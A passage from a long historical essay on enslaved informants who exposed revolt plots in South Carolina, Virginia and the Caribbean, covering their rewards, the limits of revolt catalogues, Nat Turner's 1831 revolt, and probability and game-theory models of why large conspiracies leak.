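| South Carolina, 1822 | Pencil and Scott | $1,000 and $500 | Pencil was already free; Scott's act names no owner |
| South Carolina, about 1824 | Royal | Freedom | Not recorded |

Peter took the name Desverney, and both he and George Wilson stayed and worked in Charleston. If the state paid George every year until he died in 1848, he received about $1,300 in all, a little more than Chestnut had received for Scipio.

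Peter found that his $50 annuity was not enough to live on in old age. Digital Library on American Slavery's *Petition #11385701* records that he asked the legislature for a larger one, probably in 1857, judging by the catalogue number. He was about seventy and described himself as "enfeebled" and no longer able to work to support his large family. The recorded result is "Favorable $150", which could mean a new yearly rate or a single payment. He died in 1860.

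### Paying the owner

An owner could lose a valuable person if his slave informed and the government freed the informant. Without compensation, the owner had a reason to keep the report to himself or deal with the plotters privately. Barbados tried to bypass owners by sending informants straight to a justice. But Scipio, Peter and George all took their news to their owners' households first, which gave slaveholders a chance to suppress it.

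Owners of informants also fared better financially than owners of condemned plotters. Barbados paid owners full value for an accuser but a capped price for the person he accused. Lockley points out that in South Carolina, too, compensation for an executed slave was less than his market value. A master who suspected that his slave had heard of a plot therefore had financial as well as safety reasons to get him to talk early. There is no evidence that Major Wilson thought about this when he pressed George to hide nothing.

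Chestnut got an unusually good bargain, receiving $1,100 for a man who never left the plantation. It is unclear whether Scipio kept working for him, or on what terms.

Informants cost the treasury little compared with executions. In the early 1720s Virginia's authorities had seven convicted plotters sold out of the colony instead of hanged, which Theobald attributes to the cost of compensating their owners. After Gabriel's plot the state compensated the owners of more than two dozen dead men and bought only two informants.

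### Secrecy and publicity

Legislators wanted rewards to bring forward more informants. After the Stono rebellion, South Carolina's lieutenant governor, William Bull, argued that rewarding loyal slaves "in a public manner" might encourage many others to follow their example. But the plotters' friends could also learn from a public reward whom to blame.

Barbados protected the informant by sending him away. That would not have suited Scipio, who feared his neighbours but wanted to stay where he was. South Carolina protected him through secrecy, but this kept slaves elsewhere from learning of the reward, so it could not encourage them to inform.

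Some news of the Camden case reached the public. A letter printed in a New York newspaper repeated the informant's plea that his master never tell his name, and Charleston's *City Gazette* printed Governor Williams's message recommending that the informant be freed. Someone who read the *Gazette* or heard it read aloud might have learned that a governor thought an informant deserved freedom, but not whether the man had received anything.

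Officials in South Carolina were inconsistent about concealing informants' names in 1822. Charleston's intendant left them out of the account he published in August, but four months later the legislature put "Peter", "George" and "Pencil" in the title of an act. Peter lived openly in the city for another 38 years, so a man with white protectors in a well-guarded town could evidently survive exposure. Scipio's fear could still have been reasonable on a plantation outside Camden. Butler asks what other enslaved people thought of Peter and George's rewards, but has no direct evidence of their opinions.

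### Keeping freedom scarce

Freedom was a powerful inducement because most enslaved people had no other way to get it. South Carolina's legislature restricted the other ways, which made the freedom it offered informants more valuable. From 1800, an owner who wanted to free someone had to satisfy a court that the person could support himself. From 1820, only an act of the legislature could free a slave, according to the Chicora Foundation (1997). By 1822, Colonel Prioleau could not lawfully have freed Peter on his own.

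Lawmakers did not want to grant freedom often, since each grant added to a free Black population that many whites distrusted. South Carolina's code of 1722 gave a newly freed person twelve months to leave the province, and the code of 1735 cut this to six, according to the Charleston County Public Library. If a person freed by an owner left and came back, they could be sold into slavery again. Permission to stay was therefore a valuable concession to an informant.

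The province gave freedom sparingly as a reward for fighting. In 1703 the assembly promised it to any slave who killed or captured an invader, but when legislators revived the offer in 1720, they replaced freedom with £10. After the Stono Rebellion, they paid July's owner £1,000 in local currency, about £143 sterling, and gave July his freedom and a suit of clothes. At least thirty other enslaved people received clothing and cash, but not freedom.

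An open-ended promise could free more people than the assembly expected. In 1747 the assembly freed Arrah, a coastal pilot who had returned after being held prisoner by the Spanish, and offered the same terms to anyone else who escaped from the enemy and came back. Butler has seen affidavits confirming that at least ten others had been freed by the autumn of 1748, when peace ended the arrangement. A similar standing promise to everyone who reported a plot would also have risked rewarding people who invented one.

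### Whether people informed for the reward

Pharoah, Tom, Scipio, Peter and George had no known promise of freedom when they came forward. The Virginia act of 1801 said that rewards should be offered, but it could influence only later informants. Will's case was ninety years old when Pharoah and Tom informed. Peter and George had a precedent from only six years earlier, but the state had concealed its outcome. All of them may still have hoped for something, since owners also gave private rewards that would not appear in statutes, and a trusted slave could reasonably expect gratitude for saving his master's life.

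Peter wrote in his old age that the state had granted his annuity "voluntarily and of their own accord", which suggests that he had not bargained for it. But he was asking legislators for money, and a story of disinterested loyalty was most likely to please them.

The prospect of payment is a better explanation for Billy King, who applied for his money repeatedly. It may also explain Royal, since the governor and the family of a murdered white man had both offered rewards in the hunt for Joe. But Royal's neighbours had to petition the legislature on his behalf, and King received a fraction of what he had hoped for. An enslaved person who watched either case would have learned that the authorities decided what to pay after they had the information.

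Comparing places with and without standing offers does not show whether rewards led people to inform. Puerto Rico offered freedom and money, and Ambrosio reported Xiorro's plot there in 1821, but Gardelin offered cash and the revolt on St John still surprised him. Nobody recorded how many people heard such an offer, knew of a plan and kept quiet.

Gardelin's code threatened to punish anyone who knew of a plot and did not report it, while legislatures paid only the one or two people they chose to credit. Fear of punishment could therefore motivate people who had no hope of a reward, and it fits what is known of George Wilson better than greed does. Rewards may have had a larger effect on owners, who could expect to be paid the full price of any informant they lost.

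Some informants have no recorded reward. The title of the 1822 act does not name LaRoche. The woman who warned William Mosby in 1800 had asked him not to tell, and Virginia's act of 1801 freed only Pharoah and Tom.

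## Counts of plots and revolts, and the plots nobody recorded

No reliable figure exists for the share of plots that informants stopped. Governments recorded the informants they paid, but no government kept a list of every plot. Historians have since compiled lists, but the share cannot be reliably calculated from them.

### What the catalogues count

The best-known list for the United States is Herbert Aptheker's, in *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943). According to *The Invisible War* (2019), Aptheker included an event if at least ten slaves took part, apparently seeking freedom, and people at the time called it an uprising, plot, insurrection or something equivalent. He found about 250 revolts and conspiracies. Mark (2025), in *Ten Great Slave Revolts in Colonial America and the United States*, gives Aptheker's total as 250 to 311 between about 1663 and 1860, and thinks many more went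 unreported because slaveholders wanted to prevent panic. Eugene Genovese, in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), accepts that the authorities may have suppressed evidence of some revolts, but doubts that they could have hidden a large one.

Aptheker's third condition is the most problematic because it relies on what people at the time called an event, so a plot that officials imagined can qualify as easily as a battle. The New York case of 1741 appears to meet all three conditions, yet Genovese thinks it was largely "a figment of white hysteria".

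Craton's *Testing the Chains* (1982) covers the British Caribbean from the 1640s to emancipation in 1833. He treats the revolts as part of a long class conflict and tells them as narratives, so the book is more useful for learning how particular risings began than for estimating what share of plots failed. *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, a 2022 essay from the French national library (BnF), reports that the Americas had more than 100 armed rebellions and about as many failed conspiracies. Most of them involved a few dozen people. About fifteen rebellions had at least 1,000 participants, all of them in the Caribbean and nearly half in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, between 1791 and 1793.

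Aptheker counts more cases in the United States alone than the French essay seems to count in the whole hemisphere, although the largest revolts all took place outside the United States. Most of the difference must come from different rules for which cases to include.

The ratio of failed plots to revolts also varies between sources. The French essay reports roughly one failed conspiracy for each rebellion. In a data set covering British North America and the Caribbean, Sharples found that colonial officials investigated dubious rumours of revolt twice as often as uprisings occurred.

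Even a complete list of failed plots would mix several kinds of failure. Volunteer informants exposed some plots, prisoners revealed others under torture, and the behaviour of a crowd exposed others, as in Antigua. According to the historian Patrick Breen's dissertation, *Nat Turner's Revolt*, whites in Southampton County, Virginia, found a letter in February 1802 that laid out an elaborate plot modelled on Haiti, but they never learned where the letter came from.

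### The selection problem

Colonial Williamsburg states that Virginia had no organised slave uprising until well into the nineteenth century, because somebody uncovered or betrayed every plot first. Plots that people quietly dropped before anyone discovered them could not be counted, however many there were, so the statement does not establish a betrayal rate of 100%.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading counts of recorded plots and revolts can be. Suppose that enslaved people in one region seriously planned 100 revolts over a century. They abandoned 60 without anyone telling, informants exposed 25, and 15 became revolts. Officials also reported 20 plots that never existed. In a second region, enslaved people planned only 60 revolts and abandoned none. Informants exposed 45, the other 15 became revolts, and officials invented no plots. The records of both regions would show 45 plots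 and 15 revolts.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Real plots | 100 | 60 |
| Abandoned without a trace | 60 | 0 |
| Exposed by informants | 25 | 45 |
| Became revolts | 15 | 15 |
| Invented plots | 20 | 0 |
| Stopped plots in the archive | 45 | 45 |
| Revolts in the archive | 15 | 15 |
| Apparent share stopped by informants | 75% | 75% |
| True share stopped by informants | 25% | 75% |

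A historian would find the same 60 cases in both archives and could not tell the regions apart. In the first region, the missing plots and the invented ones both exaggerate the informants' success. But the archive also understates the informants' effect, because some people would have abandoned their plots for fear of an informer. If fear ended 30 of the 60 abandoned plots, then informants, or the fear of them, stopped 55 of the 100.

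The preacher Nat Turner and four other enslaved men planned to revolt in Southampton County on 4 July 1831 but abandoned the plan. In *The Confessions of Nat Turner*, which the lawyer Thomas Gray took down in the jail, Turner said that they formed and rejected many plans, that the worry made him ill, and that the day passed. Breen (2020) notes in *Nat Turner's Rebellion* that whites saw no unrest. Historians know of the July plan only because the same men revolted seven weeks later and Turner lived long enough to describe it. If the five had given up that summer, catalogues of plots and revolts would not include them.

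After the revolt, whites also believed they had found plots that probably did not exist. *Southampton Insurrection*, an anonymous letter of 17 September 1831 in the Richmond Whig by someone with business at the trials, describes a rumour about a Black preacher near Norfolk. He had supposedly asked a congregation of 500 to raise their hands if they agreed with him, and all but two did. One of the two identified a man who had been there, and the writer understood that a court had sentenced that man to hang. The writer wondered what the courts would do with the oaths of the 498 who had raised their hands.

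A cataloguer who trusted what people at the time called events could count several conspiracies in the autumn of 1831, when there may have been only one revolt. In North Carolina, a court convicted a Black preacher named David on the word of another Black man. A newspaper extra reproduced by the Nat Turner Project reported no overt act of insurrection in the counties involved, unless sightings of several Black people together counted as one. Pleasants, who edited the Whig, complained in *Southampton Affair* about the number of "false, absurd, and idle rumors" he found in other newspapers when he got home from the county. The Whig had also believed some of the reports from North Carolina.

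### Revolts that no informant stopped

Revolts that began are easier to find in the archive, and they provide another way to test how reliable informants were. If informants were as reliable as Governor Bennett of South Carolina believed, only small or sudden plots should have become revolts. Several revolts fit that description, but the two largest do not.

The Stono Rebellion of 1739 began with a man named Cato and 22 others, according to World History Encyclopedia. Many of them may have been soldiers in the Kingdom of Kongo before their enslavement. They headed for Spanish Florida, where they could be free. Nobody recorded how long they had planned the revolt. South Carolina's government first learned of it when Lieutenant Governor William Bull met the rebels on the road by chance and rode off to raise the alarm.

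Jamaica's rising of 1760 was much larger. *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean* (Gott, 2020) reports that 400 people from a dozen plantations took part in the first outbreak, during the Easter holiday, and that thousands across the island soon joined them. Many were "Coromantins", people from the Gold Coast whom Barbadians called Cormantees. The planter Edward Long later claimed that almost every Coromantin on the island had known of the plan and that no white person had suspected it. Long wanted Jamaica to stop importing Coromantins, so he had reason to exaggerate. But a rising that drew on a dozen plantations must have had organisers on several of them, and no organiser gave it away in time.

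Planters in Saint-Domingue did get a warning. Carolyn Fick, in *The Making of Haiti* (1990), describes a meeting on 14 August 1791 at which about 200 men represented plantations across the northern plain. Many were drivers or coachmen, whom planters tended to trust. A few days later some conspirators set a fire too soon, and prisoners revealed the wider plan under questioning. Their testimony was true, although it was coerced. Whites did too little in response, and the rising began on the night of 22 August. As in Richmond, the first report was hard to believe, but a storm gave officials in Richmond an extra day to check it, and officials in Saint-Domingue had no such delay.

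Less is known about what came before the other two Caribbean and Gulf risings. In Louisiana in January 1811, hundreds of people took up arms and marched towards New Orleans. Breen counts two white people killed, and nearly 95 Black people dead by the time whites had put down the revolt. In Barbados in 1816, prisoners said talk of a rising began around the New Year, when people expected freedom to come from London and it did not. The rising began at Easter. The Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* counts 115 people executed afterwards, four of them free people of colour.

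| Revolt | Size of the planning group | Time from plan to action | Warning beforehand | Greatest reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stono 1739 | Unknown; 23 at the start | Unknown | None known | About 80 |
| Jamaica 1760 | Unknown; 400 in the first outbreak | Unknown | None known | Thousands |
| Saint-Domingue 1791 | About 200 at the main meeting | Eight days after that meeting | Yes, from prisoners | Tens of thousands |
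| Louisiana 1811 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Hundreds |
| Barbados 1816 | Unknown | Three or four months, according to prisoners | None known | Unknown |
| Southampton 1831 | Five, then seven or eight | Six months | None known | 50 to 60 |

Most of the evidence about planning comes from prisoners, and officials lost the chance to question those they quickly shot or hanged. An entry of "none known" in the table may therefore reflect missing testimony. It may also mean that an owner heard a rumour, ignored it, and later did not want to admit it.

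### Nat Turner's five men

Turner kept his purpose to himself until the solar eclipse of February 1831, which he took as the sign he had been waiting for. He then told the four men he trusted most, Hark, Henry, Nelson and Sam. Hark lived and worked with him on Joseph Travis's farm. Any of the four could have informed his owner during the next six months, and would probably have been rewarded, but none did.

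The men who planned Nat Turner's revolt knew that other plots had been exposed. According to a letter in the Richmond Whig, one recruit objected the day before the revolt that the plan could not work. A leader, whom the letter identifies as Turner, replied that their numbers would increase as they went along. He said he had kept quiet until then because Black people had often tried something similar and told several others, and "it always leaked out". *Nat Turner's Revolt*, a dissertation, argues from a trial record that the speaker was Hark and the recruit was his brother-in-law Jack. It suggests that they could have been thinking of Gabriel's plot, the Charleston plot or the Southampton letter of 1802, but it is unclear how much they knew about any of these.

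On 13 August the sun looked silvery and then blue-green over much of the eastern United States, with a dark spot visible to the naked eye. Turner decided not to wait any longer. On Saturday 20 August he, Hark and Henry arranged a dinner in the woods for the next day. They still had no plan of attack. Hark brought a pig and Henry brought brandy.

Even this small group had let the secret out, though only to friends. When Turner joined the dinner at about three o'clock on Sunday, he found two men he had not recruited. One was Will, who lived on the same farm as Sam. Turner asked how he came to be there, and Will answered that his life was worth no more than others' and his liberty was as dear to him. The other was Jack, whom Hark had fetched that morning. Jack tried to back out, but Hark kept him with the group. Jack had less than a day between hearing of the revolt and finding himself in it,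 and he spent most of that time with the men he would have had to betray.

Those who joined later had even less opportunity. The Whig's correspondent reported that some leaders guarded reluctant recruits with guns, under orders to shoot the first who tried to escape. Moses, an important witness at the trials, testified to the same thing.

The rebels took their victims completely by surprise. They entered Travis's house at night and killed the family in their beds, and for about eighteen hours nobody stopped them. They killed at least 55 white people, more than in any other slave revolt in the United States.

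Secrecy left the rebels short of weapons and men. They had not stored arms, so they set out without guns. At Travis's they took four that would shoot, several old muskets and a pound or two of powder. Turner counted fifteen men at about sunrise on Monday, about forty by nine or ten o'clock, and fifty or sixty when they turned towards Jerusalem, the county seat, where he hoped to find arms and ammunition. *Nat Turner's Revolt* concludes that the force almost certainly never reached eighty, in a parish with nearly 2,500 slaves over the age of twelve. Eighty would have been about three in every hundred, although the rebels showed little interest in recruiting women and never reached many of the men.

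Turner and his friends expected a sudden and terrible attack to bring others out, but in most places it did not. At several of the largest plantations, they found few recruits even after whites had fled. Breen thinks most people were not prepared to risk their lives against such odds. People on these plantations had heard the news and could see that the revolt was real, so ignorance of the plan does not explain why they stayed home. Recruiting earlier might have persuaded some of them to join and given the rebels time to collect weapons, but it would also have revealed the plan to hundreds of people who were likely to refuse.

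The loss of numbers weakened the revolt within a day. Near Jerusalem the rebels drove back eighteen armed white men, then ran into a second party that had heard the firing. The band scattered. Turner collected about forty men by nightfall but lost half of them when a sentinel raised a false alarm. Early on Tuesday he led about twenty to Dr Blunt's house, where Gray says two men and three boys were waiting with guns. By that evening two men were left with him.

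Enslaved people in Southampton informed only after the killing had started. Some ran ahead to warn whites, and a few families escaped. Turner hid in the fields for weeks until a dog led two Black men to him. He begged them to conceal him, but they fled. Assuming they would betray him, he left at once, and a white man named Benjamin Phipps caught him about two weeks later.

Most of this account depends on two white writers who wanted to calm the public. The Whig's correspondent set out to prove there had been no general conspiracy, and Gray told his readers that the revolt was "entirely local". Both would have welcomed evidence that few people were involved in the plot. But the rebels' lack of guns supports their claim, since a group that had been recruiting widely for months is unlikely to have started with axes. Gray also asked Turner, who knew he was about to die, whether there was a wider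 plan, and Turner said he knew of none.

### Informants and armed force

Once a revolt had begun, slaveholders almost always won. Of the 100 or more rebellions in the French essay's count, only the one in northern Saint-Domingue lasted until the government abolished slavery. Even those rebels were poorly armed, and troops soon drove them from the plain into the mountains. They survived because there were tens of thousands of them and their enemies were fighting one another. Tropical fevers then destroyed most of the 12,000 soldiers France sent in 1792, and the following year Spain went to war with France and recruited the rebels as troops.

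The revolts that began may not be a fair sample of the plots. Leaders who recruited widely ran a greater risk of betrayal, so the plots that became revolts could have been weaker than the ones that were betrayed. The defeat of those revolts therefore does not show that force would have beaten the betrayed plots too, or that informants hardly mattered. Gabriel had hundreds of recruits and meant to start by seizing the state's guns, so Richmond's militia might have had a harder job than Southampton's did.

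Genovese mainly emphasizes the odds rebels faced. On the sugar estates of the Caribbean and Brazil, 100 to 200 slaves commonly lived together, while half of those in the United States lived on farms rather than plantations. Whites were a majority across most of the South, nearly all of them had guns, and they had the support of the federal army. In Louisiana in 1811 the militia had restored order before federal troops joined in, but both sides learned from the troops' prompt arrival what to expect in another revolt. Smaller colonies depended on help from abroad. Genovese thinks the Danes would probably have lost St John in 1733 without French soldiers from Martinique.

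Jamaica's planters had local help from the Maroons, communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, who often worked in alliance with the British in the 1760s (Ford 2023, *Caribbean Slave Rebellions*). According to Genovese, Maroons elsewhere relied on their own informers on the plantations, who told them what the whites were doing.

A quarrel on the last day of Turner's revolt shows how the threat of force affected people who took neither side. White men in Southampton were still afraid to travel alone, so they had an enslaved man named Burwell carry their messages. Exum Artis, a free Black man, tried to stop him, then fetched a gun and went after him. The enslaved people who saw this begged Artis to be quiet, because they feared that white people would come and shoot or jail them.

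Enslaved people were sometimes bolder where their captors could not get armed help. Genovese points to ships carrying slaves between American ports for sale. On several, the captives took control and steered for Haiti or British protection.

He writes that one informant could ruin a plan at a delicate moment, but that every popular movement has its spies and traitors, and dealing with them is the first test of its leaders. He blames poor preparation and organisation for the failure of some of the most serious revolts. This understates the difficulty, since leaders could prepare properly only by telling more people, any of whom might inform.

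Former slaves put more weight on betrayal. In *Army Life in a Black Regiment*, Higginson asked why the men he commanded in the Civil War had not rebelled before it. The shrewder ones told him that they had had no knowledge, money, arms, drill or organisation and, "above all, no mutual confidence". They had a tradition that somebody always betrayed an insurrection. Higginson himself may have put the lack of confidence first, but the men were armed and free by then and had no reason to flatter their former owners. If many enslaved people believed the same, fear of informants stopped plots before there was anything to report.

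Armed force did more than informants to keep slavery in place, because slaveholders could defeat a revolt even without warning. Informants mainly saved white lives and spared the authorities the first days of a revolt, as the 55 dead in Southampton suggest. Fear of informants also made the militia's work easier, because it led men like Turner to set out with seven followers and no guns.

The Whig's correspondent thought slaves could become formidable only in a civil war. Thirty years later, Higginson's men had the support of an army and no longer needed secrecy. When he asked for volunteers for a dangerous task, he usually got more than he needed.

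## Models of why large secrets leak

Nat Turner and the four men he trusted kept their plot secret for six months. Hundreds of people around Richmond kept Gabriel's plot secret until almost the last moment, when several of them revealed it within a day or two. Simple probability explains much of why a large plot is harder to hide than a small one, but it explains the timing of the disclosures poorly.

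### The cost of each recruit

Suppose an organiser tells n people about a plot, and each of them informs with the same probability q, whatever the others do. Each recruit keeps quiet with probability 1 − q, so all n keep quiet with probability (1 − q)^n.

| People told | Secret survives if q = 0.1% | If q = 0.5% | If q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 20 | 98% | 90% | 82% |
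| 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 200 | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 37% | under 1% | under 0.01% |

With q at 0.5%, about 995 of 1,000 recruits would never tell anyone, yet the plot would almost certainly leak.

But a revolt also needs people to win. If each extra recruit adds the same amount to the chance of winning once the revolt begins, the chance of both keeping the secret and winning is proportional to n(1 − q)^n, where n is the number of recruits and q is the chance that any one of them betrays the plot. This is highest when n is about 1/q, which is 100 recruits if q is 1% and 200 if it is 0.5%. At the best size the secret survives only about 37% of the time, whatever q is. A betrayal is therefore not in itself evidence of bad leadership, since even an organiser who judged the risk perfectly would be betrayed in nearly two plots out of three.

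Some plans need a minimum force. If taking an arsenal requires 500 men and each has a 1% chance of informing, the chance that none of them informs is less than 1%. The organiser may then do better to tell only a few people and hope that others join once the revolt has begun, as Nat Turner did.

In the formula, n is the number of people who hear of the plan, including those who refuse to join. If half refuse, an organiser who wants 100 fighters has to tell 200 people, and if q is 1%, the chance of secrecy falls from 37% to 13%. People who refuse are probably also more likely to inform. Peter Prioleau and George Wilson in Charleston had refused, as had the young man Anna overheard on Barbados.

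The historical cases give only a rough idea of q. At least five people told someone about Gabriel's plot before the arrests. If about 500 knew of it, q was at least 1%, but that number is a guess, and others may have told owners who did nothing. In Jamaica in 1760, 400 people joined the first outbreak. If all of them had known beforehand, q must have been below 0.2% for the secret to have had at least a 50% chance of holding, but many may have learned of the plan only as it began. Turner's success in keeping his plan secret is the least informative, because even if each of his four friends had been 10% likely to inform, there was about a two-in-three chance that all four would keep quiet.

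### Adding time

A secret also becomes less safe the longer people have to keep it. In the sixteenth century, Niccolò Machiavelli warned would-be plotters that "while many conspiracies are planned, few effect their object" (*Of Conspiracies*, Standard Ebooks). Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to quantify this risk to show that faking the moon landings, for example, would have involved too many people to stay secret.

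Grimes starts with p, the probability that one conspirator leaks the secret in a given year. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation step by step. The probability that at least one of N conspirators leaks within a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year and multiplies it by t, the number of years. He assumes that leaks are rare, independent and equally likely at any time, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of no leak is then e (about 2.718) to the power of minus the expected number of leaks. The chance of exposure within t years is therefore:

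L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM, he counted 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of about four in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives almost the same figure, with 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives a p sixty times higher. Using the lowest figure, he calculated that 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only 125 could keep one for a century.

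Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only conspiracies that were exposed, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. Grimes also counted whole workforces as conspirators, which makes each person seem less likely to leak. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, notes that the NSA figure includes everyone from the director to the janitor, when the real number of conspirators could have been hundreds or even tens. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger. Hagen adds that the three cases are too different to share one rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for instance, had published their work in scientific journals.

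Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), also pointed out a mathematical mistake in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*: Grimes's formula fails when the number of conspirators changes. Grimes's curves for groups whose members died off showed the total risk of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the risk over time. His results for groups of constant size did not change.

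The formula has another weakness, which matters more for slave plots. Grimes uses the term 1 − (1 − p)^N as the number of leaks per year, but it is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The expected number of leaks therefore never exceeds one a year, however large the group. Under this formula, even a plot with a million members would have at least a 78% chance of staying secret for three months. Replacing the term with p × N removes this limit and makes almost no difference for small groups.

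With that change, 1,000 people keeping a secret for five months would face a 0.2% risk of exposure at Grimes's lowest rate and about 10% at his highest, the FBI figure. If 1% of those who knew of Gabriel's plot informed within five months, the yearly rate of informing was about a hundred times that highest rate. Those who kept quiet about the plot risked hanging, a danger government employees seldom faced for keeping a secret.

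Grimes's assumption of a steady rate fits the slave plots badly. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies his model to the pandemic, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the risk of a leak next week does not depend on how long the secret has lasted. But the three reports that reached slaveholders around Richmond all came at about the time set for the rising. If each had been equally likely to come on any of the 21 days after Gabriel's meeting at the spring, the chance of all three coming in the last two days would be less than one in a thousand. Joe LaRoche spoke two days before the date he had heard for the rising, and Joseph Packwood spoke on the morning of the rising in Demerara. Some informants, including Peter Prioleau and Anna, spoke two or three weeks earlier.

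Grimes also assumes that any leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Hagen replies that people often disbelieve or ignore leaks, and that a conspiracy can succeed if its secret lasts just long enough. Both points apply to slave revolts. Planters in Saint-Domingue had a true warning and did too little, and an overseer near Richmond apparently told nobody what he had heard from Burton's Daniel. If half of all reports have no effect, 200 recruits with a q of 1% keep their secret from the authorities 37% of the time instead of 13%. Organisers needed secrecy only until the first night of the revolt. Ross points out that arguments like Grimes's cannot rule out small conspiracies that never need new members, and Turner's nearly fit that description until its last day.

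### Recruits who influence one another

Recruits do not decide independently. Suppose that in half of all plots people trust one another and q, the chance that a given recruit informs, is 0.1%, while in the other half they do not and q is 1.9%. The average is still 1%, but a plot of 200 has a 42% chance of staying secret, compared with 13% if q were 1% in every plot. Nearly all the plots that stay secret are those in which people trust one another. A formula that assumes independence can therefore understate the chance that a large plot stays secret.

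Organisers tried to lower q by recruiting relatives and friends, as Spady found in Charleston, but some of those friends also had close ties to whites. If 195 recruits each have a q of 0.2%, the chance that all of them keep the secret is 68%. Adding five people who are each 20% likely to tell reduces that to 22%. Those five add far more risk than the other 195 combined, and an organiser may not know who they are.

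Informants also persuaded one another. LaRoche informed only with Wilson beside him, and Pharoah and Tom went to Mosby Sheppard together. An organiser who treated the two men in such a pair as independent risks would have misjudged the risk each man posed.

How much damage a leak does depends on how the plotters are connected. Spady suggests that the Charleston plot may have been a chain, in which Denmark Vesey was one articulate link, rather than a wheel with Vesey at the hub. People along a chain hear different and even conflicting versions of the plot, which could explain some contradictions in the testimony. An informant in a chain can name only the people next to him. Peter Prioleau could lead the authorities only to William Paul, and the investigation nearly stopped there. At Richmond, written lists removed this protection, because Ben Woolfolk had seen many names on them that he would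 not otherwise have known.

### The choice to tell

So far q has been a fixed number, but a recruit has reasons for telling or keeping quiet. Let s be the chance he gives the rising of succeeding, V what success would be worth to him, and P what he expects to suffer if it fails. If he keeps quiet, he can expect sV − (1 − s)P. If he tells, he gets R − F, where R is the reward and F is what telling costs him, such as revenge or the death of a friend. He tells if:

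R − F > sV − (1 − s)P

Suppose that V and P are both 100, F is 20 and there is no reward. He tells if he thinks the rising has less than a 40% chance of succeeding. A reward worth 30 raises this threshold to 55%. Without a reward, removing the fear of revenge raises it from 40% to 50%, while halving the punishment he expects for staying silent lowers it from 40% to 20%. A government could therefore get more reports by paying informants, protecting them or punishing silence. Philip Gardelin's code for the Danish islands tried all three, but rebels still took the fort on St John.

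A recruit's belief in success, s, depends partly on what he expects others to do. If he thinks someone else will talk, s falls and he has more reason to talk first, whereas trusting everyone to keep quiet raises s and gives him more reason to do the same. The same people could therefore either keep the secret or betray it, depending on what they expected of each other, and Higginson's soldiers had learned to expect betrayal.

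Recruiters tried to raise s by exaggerating their numbers. LaRoche said he would have joined rebels marching past his house. He had little to bring, just some fishing line and grain. Spady suspects he would have answered differently if he had expected a few rebels to march into a massacre. In the model, such a man's s is low in private and rises when he sees a crowd.

The choice also changes with time. Months before a rising, the plotters may still lose interest, in which case someone who stays silent loses nothing and someone who tells loses F. That possibility disappears as the day approaches. According to Spady, Wilson wept only when Rolla Bennett said he could not give up a plan that was days away. The falling chance that the plotters will lose interest explains late reports better than a steady leak rate does.

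Wilson is harder to explain with the rest of the model. Spady finds no sign that Wilson and LaRoche discussed punishment by whites as a reason to tell. A modeller could count Wilson's fear of damnation as a penalty for silence, but could make that penalty as large as they liked, so the formula would then fit anything he might have done.

### The race after the first arrest

Arrest sharply changes a conspirator's choice about whether to talk. In a simple example, two prisoners each have a 30% chance of hanging if both keep quiet. If only one talks, the court spares him and hangs the other. If both talk, it spares whoever spoke first, so each has a 50% chance of hanging. Each man is safer talking whatever the other does, but if both talk, each is more likely to hang than if both had kept quiet.

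Landeo and Spier (2020), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, generalise this to groups. They show that the authorities deter crime most effectively by giving the largest discount to the first offender who reports, a smaller one to the next, and so on. Everyone then hurries to report, which Landeo and Spier call a "race to the courthouse". The expected fine also rises with the size of the group, which discourages people from forming large ones. In the experiment reported in *Ordered Leniency*, both mild and strong versions of the policy led participants to report themselves promptly.

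The Charleston court offered a different bargain, and seems to have rewarded prisoners more for how much they told it than for how quickly they came forward. Monday Gell saved himself even though he began to testify only after the court had condemned him. The reporters in Landeo and Spier's model took part in the harm, but in Charleston a prisoner who had done nothing had the same reason to talk as a guilty one, and he could earn leniency only by inventing something.

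A race among prisoners to confess also cannot explain why Pharoah, Packwood or Anna informed, since nobody had been arrested when they spoke. It applies to what happened after a volunteer informant had given the authorities someone to arrest.

### Hiding who told

Plotters can take revenge only if they can work out who informed. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models a principal who wants to stop a wrongdoer and relies on a monitor to report him. The wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. In a slave society, the principal was the government, the monitor was a recruit who might inform, and the wrongdoers, in the government's eyes, were the plotters.

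If the government raids whenever the recruit reports and never otherwise, a raid proves that he told. The plotters can threaten to kill him after any raid, and if he believes them he stays silent, so they never have to carry out the threat. If the government instead raids after 60% of reports, and 20% of the time when it has heard nothing, telling raises the chance of a raid by 40 percentage points instead of 100, so the threat deters him less. If the plotters had thought him equally likely to tell or stay silent, they would be 75% sure after a raid that he had told. Carrying out the threat would therefore sometimes mean killing a man who had told the government nothing.

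Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too closely to reports ends up receiving none. A successful policy has to blur the link between the report and the response, which means sometimes not acting on good information.

In 1692 the Barbados assembly required justices to bring the informant face to face with the accused. At Camden, the authorities instead seized all the suspects at once and jailed the informant Scipio, who had begged for secrecy, along with them. Patrols may also have protected informants unintentionally, because where they routinely searched cabins, a search did not prove that anyone had talked.

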